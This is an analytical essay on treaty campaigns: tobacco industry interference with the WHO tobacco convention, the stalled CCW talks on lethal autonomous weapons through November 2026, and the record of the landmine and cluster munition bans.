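US lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal records, so historians know more about the industry's lobbying than about most secret campaigns. Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, reviewed more than 4,500 documents and found 1,366 relevant to the treaty. Their account relies mainly on records from British American Tobacco, the source of 84 of the 119 documents they cite. Another 28 came from Philip Morris.

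The companies took the treaty seriously from the beginning. One document called it an "unprecedented challenge to the tobacco industry's freedom to continue doing business". Companies developed eight main arguments against the treaty. The table shows four, with the evidence that contradicted each.

| Argument | How the companies spread it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty would ruin farmers and poor economies | Growers' associations and trade unions | The World Bank found in 1999 that tobacco control would benefit most economies |
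| Tobacco is a problem for rich countries | Friendly think tanks, newspaper articles and a speech by BAT's chairman at the World Economic Forum | The WHO expected 70% of tobacco deaths to occur in developing countries by 2025 |
| The treaty would break trade law | Legal analyses and short briefing papers for ministers | A joint report by the WHO and the World Trade Organization in 2002 found no inherent conflict |
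| The WHO has no authority to make such a treaty | Lawyers and policy papers | Two legal analyses that BAT itself commissioned concluded that it did |

The other four arguments were that the treaty infringed national sovereignty, that the WHO had broken the principles of good governance by excluding companies, that voluntary measures would work better, and that other industries would be next.

Philip Morris employed Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin, a consultancy known for studying activist movements for corporations. It sorted activists into radicals, idealists, realists and opportunists, so that clients could isolate the radicals and bargain with the rest. For the FCTC, it sorted governments into leaders, supporters, swing states and states likely to block or weaken the treaty. It noted that some proposals would help many developing countries but seriously harm others, and that such disputes were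 slow to resolve and often left bitterness. Roger Bate, an economist with long-standing ties to the industry, suggested dividing the treaty's supporters by bringing together academics who worked on malaria, to set poor countries against rich ones and specialists in infectious disease against campaigners on other health problems.

Tobacco companies knew that few people trusted them, so they looked for others to speak for them. Their most useful partner was the International Tobacco Growers Association, which they had founded and funded. It warned that the treaty would be disastrous for millions of farming families. In 1999 Shabanji Opukah of BAT wrote that the association was supposed to work for the company "at extreme arms length", and that BAT should make sure it was in the "driver's seat". The association lobbied governments and UN officials in Geneva, commissioned a hostile review of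 the World Bank's research and hoped to persuade states to ask for an economic impact assessment, which would delay the treaty. It also targeted ECOSOC, which accredits NGOs. An industry document claimed that the WHO met major resistance from tobacco-growing countries when it presented its plans to ECOSOC in July 1999.

BAT also courted the International Chamber of Commerce, which it valued as a "neutral platform". BAT's chairman joined the governing body of the chamber's British branch, and in April 2001 he urged the chamber's secretary general to seek consultative status so that it could represent business at the talks. A former employee of Imperial Tobacco represented the International Organization for Standardization, which sets technical standards, at the negotiations. Health groups used the same entry points, and delegates could not have known from an organization's name alone who was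 behind it.

Philip Morris went furthest in separating its public position from its private one. It publicly emphasised its common ground with the WHO and said it broadly sympathised with the treaty, while internally it discussed finding third parties that could oppose the treaty more aggressively than it could.

Weishaar and colleagues found that Germany, Russia, Spain and Turkey emerged as the tobacco companies' most useful allies after intense lobbying. Russia and Turkey opposed giving the treaty precedence over trade agreements. But the company documents do not show that the industry's voluntary programmes substantially affected the international talks, or that its delaying tactics were particularly successful. The researchers also caution that company staff had reasons to exaggerate their results when reporting to their superiors.

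The industry sometimes had more success lobbying at home. Argentina's tobacco industry lobbied for two resolutions that barred the country from signing any treaty regulating tobacco production or consumption there. Argentina signed the FCTC anyway in September 2003, but had not ratified it nearly nine years later.

The industry also tried to bring economic, trade and justice ministries into decisions that health ministries would otherwise have made. Brazil, a major tobacco grower, found a defence against this. *Brazil and the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* describes how the country set up a commission of nine ministries in 1999, including agriculture and trade, to agree on a single national position. Ambassador Santiago Alcazar, who had worked on the issue in the foreign ministry, said its presence in Geneva showed the industry that the government was united. Companies could still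 lobby individual ministries, but those ministries had already agreed on a position.

NGOs countered the industry mainly by exposing its tactics. The Zambia Consumer Association found out that the industry had telephoned Zambia's delegates in Geneva to lobby them, and Infact published this in a 2003 report on the industry's interference. The WHO also investigated the industry, and in 2000 an expert committee appointed by Brundtland used the companies' own documents to describe how they had worked for years to undermine the WHO's tobacco programme.

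### Article 5.3

The evidence of interference also shaped Article 5.3 of the treaty, which requires members, when they make health policy on tobacco, to "protect these policies from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. Neither of the weapon bans has a comparable rule for arms manufacturers. *Redressing the Corporate Cultivation of Consumption*, an article on how health advocates can counter powerful companies, treats Article 5.3 as one of the treaty's main achievements because it gave governments rules for dealing with the industry as well as for regulating its products.

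The article is one sentence long and does not explain how to protect a policy. In November 2008 the conference of the parties, where the treaty's members decide how to carry it out, adopted guidelines in Durban. They start from the principle that the industry's interests and those of public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". Under the guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, and the meetings should be transparent. Governments should refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry, prevent conflicts of interest among their staff, give companies no privileges and not endorse their charitable projects. They should treat state-owned tobacco companies the same as private ones. The guidelines also cover whom governments appoint to their delegations.

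The guidelines are not binding, so countries have to turn them into their own rules. *Supporting Pacific Island Countries to Strengthen Their Resistance to Tobacco Industry Interference* describes why this mattered in Solomon Islands. While a team of advisers was visiting, staff of the local tobacco company turned up unexpectedly at the health ministry to discuss a pending tobacco law, and the ministry had no explicit guidelines for dealing with them. The company then claimed in the national newspaper that the law would harm jobs and development, the same argument that growers' groups had made in Geneva.

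The WHO applies the same principle to organisations that take the industry's money. In 2017 Philip Morris International funded the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which said it wanted to end smoking. According to *Public health round-up*, a column in the WHO's journal, the foundation asked the WHO's Executive Board in early 2019 to consider working with it. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus refused and advised governments to do the same.

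NGOs still need approval to observe the treaty's conferences. Sircar, Yadav and Bialous (2021), in *Assessing sector representation of non-state actors*, reviewed the records of the first eight conferences, up to 2018. After the first conference, 43 organisations applied to be observers and 17 succeeded. The early conferences accepted every applicant, but later ones turned down more and more. Rejected applicants included tobacco companies and their front groups, but also anti-smoking groups that worked in only a few places and applicants with incomplete forms. From the third conference on, only 11 to 13 NGOs attended each time, and nearly all worked on health. Only one, the Southeast Asia Tobacco Control Alliance, was both based in poorer countries and focused mainly on representing them. Other groups from these countries depend largely on umbrella bodies such as the Framework Convention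 Alliance, which by then had more than 500 members.

A strict conflict-of-interest rule suits tobacco control because governments do not need the industry's help to tax cigarettes or require warnings on packs. It would be much harder to apply where regulators depend on companies for technical knowledge, as they do with advanced AI.

### What campaigners failed to get

The final text requires members to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship, with an exception for countries whose constitutions do not allow a complete ban. The United States had insisted that its constitution did not allow one. Health warnings must cover at least 30% of the main surfaces of a pack, and the treaty encourages larger ones. Multinational Monitor complained that many other measures, including tobacco taxes, were not mandatory. Campaigners also failed to get clear rules on what happens when health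 measures conflict with trade agreements, or on whether tobacco companies are liable for the harm they cause. The treaty only calls on governments to consider liability.

Campaigners hoped that later agreements would fill some of these gaps, and the treaty's members adopted a protocol on smuggling in 2012. Huber and Arendt-Manning acknowledge that progress in applying the treaty has been slow, and they blame the industry and a shortage of money.

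### The Dirty Ashtray in 2025

The eleventh conference of the parties met in Geneva from 17 to 22 November 2025, with more than 1,600 participants. It ended with calls for governments to do more about tobacco's environmental damage and to hold companies liable, an issue on which campaigners had lost in 2003. But industry lobbying and disputes between governments held up decisions on new nicotine products and pollution, according to *'Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference' Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (Sassmannshausen, 2025).

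Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Parties at COP11 Make Important Progress, But Tobacco Industry Interferes* (2025) announced that governments had adopted measures to support "forward-looking" policies, such as cutting the nicotine in cigarettes. ASH's *COP11 Synopsis* (2025) states more precisely that the decision invited members to note an expert report on such policies and to consider them.

The Framework Convention Alliance, now called the Global Alliance for Tobacco Control, still gives out the Dirty Ashtray. In 2025 it gave one to New Zealand, which had been among its partners in the original negotiations. *GATC Awards at COP11 Draw Criticism*, an article in the trade magazine Tobacco Reporter, quotes the Alliance as saying that the country was "trying to portray their current tobacco control plan as a success". In 2024 New Zealand's government had repealed a law that would have banned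 tobacco sales to anyone born after 2008, and it relies heavily on smokers switching to vapes.

Supporters of harm reduction, who want smokers to have safer sources of nicotine, objected strongly. Filter's *"Ugly" COP11 Attacks THR, But Nations Avert Worst Damage* reports that New Zealand's smoking rate fell from 16.4% to 6.8% in little more than a decade, and notes that the treaty itself recognises harm reduction as a form of tobacco control. The Coalition of Asia Pacific Tobacco Harm Reduction Advocates said in a statement on the New Zealand news site Scoop that the Alliance had dismissed this progress as "tobacco industry interference". Filter's publisher has accepted grants from tobacco and vaping companies, so there is reason for caution about its view of the conference, but the low smoking rate is not in doubt.

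The shaming award depends on delegates sharing the Alliance's idea of good policy. In 2003 most of them did, and few governments would openly defend weak warnings or cigarette advertising. Tobacco control specialists disagree about vaping, so a government that gets the award for its vaping policy can answer with its own figures and find respectable allies. The Alliance's objection was partly about whether the vaping policy deserved credit for the fall in smoking, and an award cannot settle that empirical question. A few weeks later, the E-Cigarette Summit in Britain honoured Ben Youdan, a New Zealand anti-smoking campaigner, for promoting the country's approach to vaping. Tobacco Reporter's *New Zealand's Conflicting Awards Panned by CAPHRA* (2025) notes that this prize was also called the Orchid Award.

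## Why is there still no treaty on autonomous weapons?

Governments adopted the landmine and cluster munition treaties about five years after campaigners formed their coalitions, and the tobacco treaty after four. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in April 2013, but governments have still not started negotiating a treaty. Inexperience does not explain the delay, since Jody Williams helped to found the campaign and Mary Wareham, who had set up Landmine Monitor, coordinated it for its first eight years. It has grown to more than 250 member organisations.

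### Thirteen years of talks

The campaign got autonomous weapons onto the CCW's agenda within months, when the parties agreed in November 2013 to discuss them. Carpenter had listed the issue among the neglected causes only two years earlier. The parties held expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any party may attend, and the group adopts its reports by consensus.

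In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but the United States and Russia were among the countries that opposed it. The next year the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles instead. These affirm that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, two points that hardly any government had disputed. Another attempt to get a mandate failed at the CCW's review conference in December 2021.

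Two years later the parties agreed on wording that both sides could accept. According to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), published by the campaign's research arm, Automated Decision Research, they asked the GGE for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary code, so opponents of a treaty could help write this one without accepting that it would bind them. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, combined governments' proposals into a single draft, the "rolling text", and revised it over three years, with 30 days of formal meetings. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026 more than 70 states had said the same.

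Campaigners also took the issue to the General Assembly, where states vote. In its First Committee, which handles disarmament, 156 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025, and 163 supported one in October 2026. The United States voted for similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but against the one in 2025.

These resolutions are not binding, and support falls as the commitment becomes more specific. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, but far fewer had called for negotiations to begin. The table lists the main counts, most of which come from the campaign.

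| States | Date | What they had done |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | October 2026 | Voted for the First Committee's resolution |
| 130 | August 2026 | Expressed support for a binding instrument |
| 98 | November 2026 | Supported a binding CCW protocol or were open to one |
| 76, including 70 CCW parties | September 2026 | Supported moving to negotiations |
| 42 | September 2025 | Joined Brazil's statement on the rolling text |

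The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* mentions only supporters, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as also including states that were merely open to the idea.

### Scientists in place of generals

Campaigners against autonomous weapons turned to computer scientists for support, whereas the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had drawn on the authority of retired generals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on risks from AI and other technologies, published an open letter in 2015 calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. In 2018 the institute organised a pledge by companies, including the AI laboratory DeepMind,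 not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons.

Its best-known contribution is *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, presented to diplomats in Geneva in November 2017. In the film, swarms of tiny drones use face recognition to hunt down politicians and students. It showed the harm autonomous weapons might do at a time when campaigners had almost no real victims to point to. Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, countered that governments could defend against such drones and had little reason to mass-produce them for use against civilians.

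In September 2026 the institute co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office and the ICRC, where ministers called for negotiations to start that November (Future of Life Institute, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026). Scientists helped convince people that the technology was real and close, but there is less evidence that they swayed any government that opposes a treaty. Companies' promises have proved easy to reverse. In 2025 Google, DeepMind's owner, dropped its own commitment not to build AI for weapons.

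### What campaigners changed in the text

The campaign's influence is clearest in the words diplomats use. Article 36, an NGO co-founded by Thomas Nash, the former coordinator of the cluster munitions coalition, began arguing in 2013 that people must keep "meaningful human control" over attacks. This shifted the debate from how dangerous the machines might become to what people must do. In September 2026 the whole GGE, including Russia and the United States, agreed that using these weapons in compliance with the laws of war requires control and human judgment.

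Only part of this phrase came from NGOs. A Pentagon directive of November 2012 already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and American diplomats preferred that wording for years. The agreed text combines the American and NGO wording but drops "meaningful", the word that campaigners cared about most.

Campaigners can claim less credit for the two-tier approach, in which states ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The campaign first demanded a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. It moved towards the two-tier approach after the ICRC proposed a version in 2021 and several governments developed others. In September 2026, France told the other parties that the GGE's report followed this approach, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But the GGE's first tier mainly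 covers weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, which are already illegal to use. The campaign and the ICRC also want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, which the GGE never seriously considered.

The group finished its work in the early hours of 5 September, after losing several provisions that most delegations had supported. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists the changes that Russia, the United States and others insisted on:

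- The text no longer covers the design and development of the weapons.
- It refers only to the laws of war, and no longer to international law as a whole.
- It does not mention ethical considerations.
- It does not require systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable or traceable.

Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed these changes at the last minute. The chair called the result monumental, and the group had at least agreed for the first time on what a lethal autonomous weapon system is. On Betsill and Corell's scale, the campaign's influence would be moderate, because the campaign shaped how governments discussed the weapons but has not created any obligations for them.

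### Five days in November

The Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, was the parties' chance to turn the GGE's text into a mandate for a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to negotiate it in one year.

The CCW was already struggling with routine business. Its annual meeting in 2025 skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, a bulletin from the disarmament NGO Reaching Critical Will. In the week before the review conference, Russia held up two other CCW meetings, which ended without adopting their agendas. According to Løvold (2026), *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, Russia would let the meetings proceed only if observers spoke in a single segment at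 the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". If any state complained that an observer had broken this rule, the whole segment would stop.

Russia aimed the rule at the European Union, an observer that often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine, but the rule would also have covered NGOs. Ireland said the rule would give states "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States also objected, although it shared Russia's opposition to a treaty.

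Russia blocked the review conference's agenda on the Monday, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported, so delegates met informally instead. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026), citing Politico, writes that Russia "kept out" observers, a stricter measure than the limits on speaking time it had demanded the week before. Whether or not it did, the informal talks took place off camera and behind closed doors, where observers have the fewest rights.

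The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Early in the week, a clear majority still supported the seven countries' proposal, but under consensus, negotiators had to change the wording to meet each objection. Løvold (2026) tracks how the drafts changed in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| When | What the draft mandate proposed |
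|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first presumed to be a protocol, then without that presumption |
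| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument |

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he relies partly on unnamed delegates. But his account matches the wording Reuters quotes from one of Friday's drafts in *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026). Russia's head of delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

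Supporters of a treaty made most of the concessions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions in the final hours, and a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they had feared leaving with nothing. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had said on Friday that having no deal "would be terrible for the world". Negotiators announced an agreement at 4:30 on Saturday morning, more than ten hours after the conference was due to end.

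The decision gives the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will report in 2028. The parties will wait until the group has finished drafting to decide whether the result becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

The mandate's verb matters less than the night-long argument over it might suggest. The General Assembly asked a committee to "elaborate" a cybercrime convention, and a treaty followed. But the Assembly had named a convention as the goal, while the CCW's parties named only an instrument. The new mandate is still slightly stronger than the old one, which asked only for elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*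 (2026). The ICRC said it regretted the outcome, and the campaign called the mandate watered-down.

### The opponents' case

Russia argues that the laws of war already apply to weapons that use AI, so there is no need for new prohibitions. It told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. In a 2024 working paper, it also said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

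The US position is less absolute. In September the US delegate said the group needed more time to spell out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified system needs a new legal review. The United States suggested expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges on how each country carries out its obligations. India wants any rules to leave room for research and peaceful uses, opposes "stigmatization" of the technology, and says states face different security realities. Israel also opposes binding rules.

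The claim that existing law is enough has some merit, because a commander who launches an autonomous weapon must still distinguish civilians from combatants and weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. But an advocacy paper, ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), points out that people who use these weapons will probably not know who or what they will hit, or when and where. That makes the expected harm hard to weigh. The United States also concedes that the rules are not yet clear when it asks for more work on how they apply, although governments could clarify them in guidelines instead of a treaty.

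China's position has been less clear. It told the September meeting that it supports developing rules within the CCW, and asked for a mandate reached by consensus.

### How much does the veto explain?

Campaigners mainly blame the consensus rule. Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's chair, said the conference had produced an "empty agreement". Under a two-thirds rule, 86 of the CCW's 128 parties could have adopted a mandate. The campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding protocol or were open to one, so the seven countries' proposal would have passed if at least 86 of them were parties and voted for it.

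But the CCW's consensus rule also blocked bans on landmines and cluster munitions, until Canada moved the landmine talks out of the CCW and Norway did the same for cluster munitions. No government has yet done this for autonomous weapons. The rule therefore explains why the CCW has not produced a treaty, but not why supporters of a treaty have kept negotiating there for more than twelve years.

Military value is a bigger reason for the lack of a treaty. Landmines had become less and less important to many of the armies that gave them up, whereas armies are now investing heavily in autonomy, partly because a drone that finds its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month before the conference. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted binding rules, although Britain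 and Japan had eventually joined both earlier bans. France asked for a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument". Campaigners therefore lacked several of the wealthy allies whose support had made the earlier treaties worthwhile even without the United States.

However, a government's military interest in autonomous weapons does not determine its position. Stop Killer Robots points out that some states that joined Brazil's 2025 statement have declared an interest in using these weapons. They may expect rules to restrain their rivals too.

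The difficulty of defining autonomous weapons held up the talks for years, but it has become a weaker excuse. Autonomy is harder to define than a landmine or a bomblet because it is something a weapon does, not an object a deminer can hold. The same drone may have a human pilot one day and pick its own targets after a software update. But the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already contained a provisionally agreed working definition. In September the United States praised the group for agreeing on a characterization that had "long eluded" it, but two months later the United States still opposed a binding mandate.

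The campaign also had few victims to speak for it, unlike the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. For most of the past thirteen years, campaigners against autonomous weapons were warning about a future danger. Stop Killer Robots now says that armies are using such weapons in places such as Ukraine, but activists told the Associated Press in November that deployment was still limited to select instances. Particular cases are hard to prove because a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person chose the target.

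In 1995 the CCW's parties agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before these weapons had many victims. But the ban was narrow, and armies gave up little because they kept their other military lasers. A lack of victims is probably a serious obstacle to a ban only when the weapon is valuable.

### Copying the wrong campaign?

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (*Contemporary Security Policy*, 2021), the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the successful campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They argued that it was unlikely to win a binding treaty because it had modelled itself on those campaigns instead of fitting its strategy to autonomous weapons.

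Rosert and Sauer worried most about the campaigners' argument that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Nobody could make a landmine tell them apart, but engineers can improve a targeting system, and the argument weakens each time they do. Russia's claim that these weapons could spare civilians depends on such improvements. In an earlier article, Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to lead with human dignity, because leaving a decision to kill to a machine would be objectionable even if the machine never made a mistake.

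The first part of this critique holds up well, but the advice is harder to assess. Campaigners do make the ethical argument, and Pope Leo XIV has joined the calls for binding rules. Yet Russia and the United States had the reference to ethics, among other things, removed from the GGE's text, so a campaign built mainly on dignity might have run into the same opposition. The campaign has also moved away from the landmine model by centring its demands on human control and accepting regulation for some weapons. *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, a commentary in the newsletter Transformer, criticises a "ban or bust" mentality, but that no longer described the campaign's demands in 2026.

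The part of the landmine model that campaigners and their allies did not copy is Canada's decision to negotiate outside the CCW.

### Whether to leave the CCW

Many NGOs now want to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Tegmark urged frustrated governments to "take the issue elsewhere". Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, has asked Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process modelled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties. In a comment on Løvold's article, Paul Hannon, a veteran of both campaigns, wrote that the CCW had achieved "nothing of substance since 1995". That is a little harsh, since its parties adopted a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003, though that protocol is now 23 years old.

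Supporters of leaving have an agreed text to start from, which neither Canada nor Norway had when they issued their invitations. They could also restore what the GGE cut in September and add a ban on weapons that target people. If the talks stay where they are, the same governments can block the report in 2028 as easily as they blocked the mandate.

Some of the strongest objections to moving the talks to another forum come from South Africa, which wants negotiations and helped to bring other African states into the landmine process. It told the September meeting that a move would deepen divisions, and it wants the countries with the most advanced weapons to take part. South Korea and India also warned against fragmentation, and Japan stressed the importance of including the major players. Russia called discussion in any other forum "counterproductive", though it has an obvious interest in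 keeping the talks where it has a veto.

The objection is stronger for autonomous weapons than it was for landmines. Landmines did most of their harm in countries that could join a ban and receive help with clearance. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out governments with some of the most advanced autonomous weapons, and their opponents would have less reason to accept limits. Other governments may also decide that the CCW text is as much as the major powers will ever endorse. *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, an article from the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, considers staying in the CCW, moving to another forum and relying on voluntary pledges, and finds little certainty in any of them.

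States might be able to avoid the veto without leaving the CCW straight away by using Article 8 of the convention. Any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN must call a conference open to all states if a majority of the parties agrees. Stop Killer Robots puts the threshold at 65, and 70 parties had already backed negotiations by September, when Panama raised this option at that month's meeting. But Article 8 requires states to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could attend the conference and demand consensus there too.

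The General Assembly could instead open negotiations by majority vote, the way it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty. The 163 votes in October suggest that a mandate could pass there, but some of those governments supported the resolution because it left the talks in Geneva. A government could also host talks with a small group of states, as Norway did in 2007. The text is ready for either route, and campaigners have until the GGE reports in 2028 to find a government willing to try.

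## Do these treaties work when major powers stay outside?

If governments move the autonomous weapons talks out of the CCW, they will probably get a treaty without the United States and Russia. Neither country has ever joined the landmine or cluster munition bans, so what governments did after adopting those bans is the best available evidence of what such a treaty can achieve.

### What members did about mines

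The clearest effect of the Mine Ban Treaty was on its members' arsenals. Landmine Monitor (2025) counts 94 member states that have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, according to earlier editions. The 2025 edition lists 12 producers, all outside the treaty, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be actively making or developing the mines.

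Casualties fell for years and then rose again. The Monitor recorded about 25 a day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013, the lowest rate up to then. In 2025 it recorded 6,929 people killed or injured, or 19 a day, the most since 2020, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). These totals include casualties from other explosives left over from wars. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, accounted for half of the 2025 casualties.

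Casualty totals are a poor measure of the treaty's effect because they rise and fall with wars, and because armed groups make many of the mines themselves. In 2024, improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties and factory-made mines caused 1,540. Governments can destroy their stocks and close their factories without stopping these groups from making mines. The ICBL failed to get explicit rules for such groups into the treaty in 1997.

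A better test is whether governments' own armies use mines. The Monitor's 2026 edition found new use of anti-personnel mines by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Of these, only Ukraine belongs to the treaty, which has 162 members. That is a good record for the members, although governments that expected to need mines were the least likely to join.

Clearing mined land has gone more slowly. Of the 32 members that still have clearance deadlines, 26 have been working on clearance for 20 years or more. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the Mines Advisory Group, one of the campaign's founders, gives 2025 totals of 163 square kilometres cleared and 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed. The United States has never joined the treaty but was the biggest donor for this work in 2024.

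### Five members leave

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five border Russia and gave its invasion of Ukraine as their reason.

Finland had joined the landmine ban treaty in 2012 despite its long border with Russia. According to Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the landmine ban treaty puts civilians at risk* (2025), Finland finished destroying a stockpile of one million mines in 2015, and Poland destroyed more than a million by April 2016. Both countries gave up weapons they already had, so the treaty probably changed what they did for a decade. Leaving it did not restore their stockpiles. *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Finland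 expects the first models from its new production programme in 2027. Lithuania also plans to make mines with Finland, according to Brussels Signal (2025).

The treaty's other members could do little about the exits. A state may leave on six months' notice, and the remaining members cannot refuse. At their meeting in December 2025 they expressed "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak.

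Ukraine could not leave in the same way because, under Article 20, a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing country is engaged in an armed conflict. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty, a step the treaty does not provide for. The other members rejected this in their final report and asked Ukraine to keep working with them. The Monitor, which the ICBL runs, has reported mine use by Ukraine and far more extensive use by Russia.

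The rule against leaving in wartime did not stop Ukraine, which believed it was fighting for survival, but it kept Ukraine legally bound. The five states that left had to do so in peacetime and in public, with months for others to object.

### American policy since 1997

Landmine Monitor's *United States* reports that in 1994 the United States became the first country to call for the "eventual elimination" of anti-personnel mines, and that after Clinton refused to sign the treaty, his administration set 2006 as its goal for joining. His successors kept changing course, and by late 2024 the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, had counted seven US landmine policy statements since 1996.

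| Date | President | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Bush | Dropped the goal of joining the treaty |
| 2014 | Obama | Ended production and purchases, and limited use to Korea |
| 2020 | Trump | Allowed mines that self-destruct or deactivate anywhere in the world |
| 2022 | Biden | Restored the Korea-only limit and aimed to join eventually |
| 2024 | Biden | Sent mines to Ukraine as a "limited exception" |
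| 2025 | Trump | Removed the geographic limits again |

American forces behaved much more consistently than this. They last used anti-personnel mines in large numbers in 1991, in Iraq and Kuwait, and the Stimson Center records only one later case, a single mine in Afghanistan in 2002. American factories last made the mines in 1997, and the government exported none from 1992 until it supplied Ukraine. The 2020 policy allowed wider use, but commanders did not take advantage of it.

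The current policy comes from a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 2 December 2025, which ordered a 90-day review and set interim rules. These rules (Department of War, 2025) let regional commanders authorise mines "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", with no geographic limit. But every activated mine must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it. American troops still may not use mines that stay live indefinitely.

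Several of these limits come from the CCW's amended protocol of 1996, which campaigners found so weak that they turned to Canada. The United States is a party to the protocol, so it has legal duties on mines that the stronger Mine Ban Treaty, which it has not joined, cannot impose. The US self-destruct rule goes further than the protocol requires, but it is unclear how much protection self-destruct mechanisms offer. The US Government Accountability Office found that self-destructing mines used in the Gulf War had failed 150 times more often than the Pentagon reported, according to FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobby group that wants the United States to join the Mine Ban Treaty.

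In March 2026 American aircraft reportedly scattered anti-vehicle mines in or near populated areas of Iran. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) cites geolocated images of mines from the Gator system. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, but Gator was designed to drop anti-personnel mines along with them. American negotiators in Oslo tried to exempt Gator and other mixed systems.

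### Cluster munitions in Ukraine

By the end of 2023, the members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. None of the countries known to have used the weapon in 2025 was among the 112 members, according to the news site Nukta. The aid organisation DanChurchAid lists confirmed use in 2025 and early 2026 by Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine.

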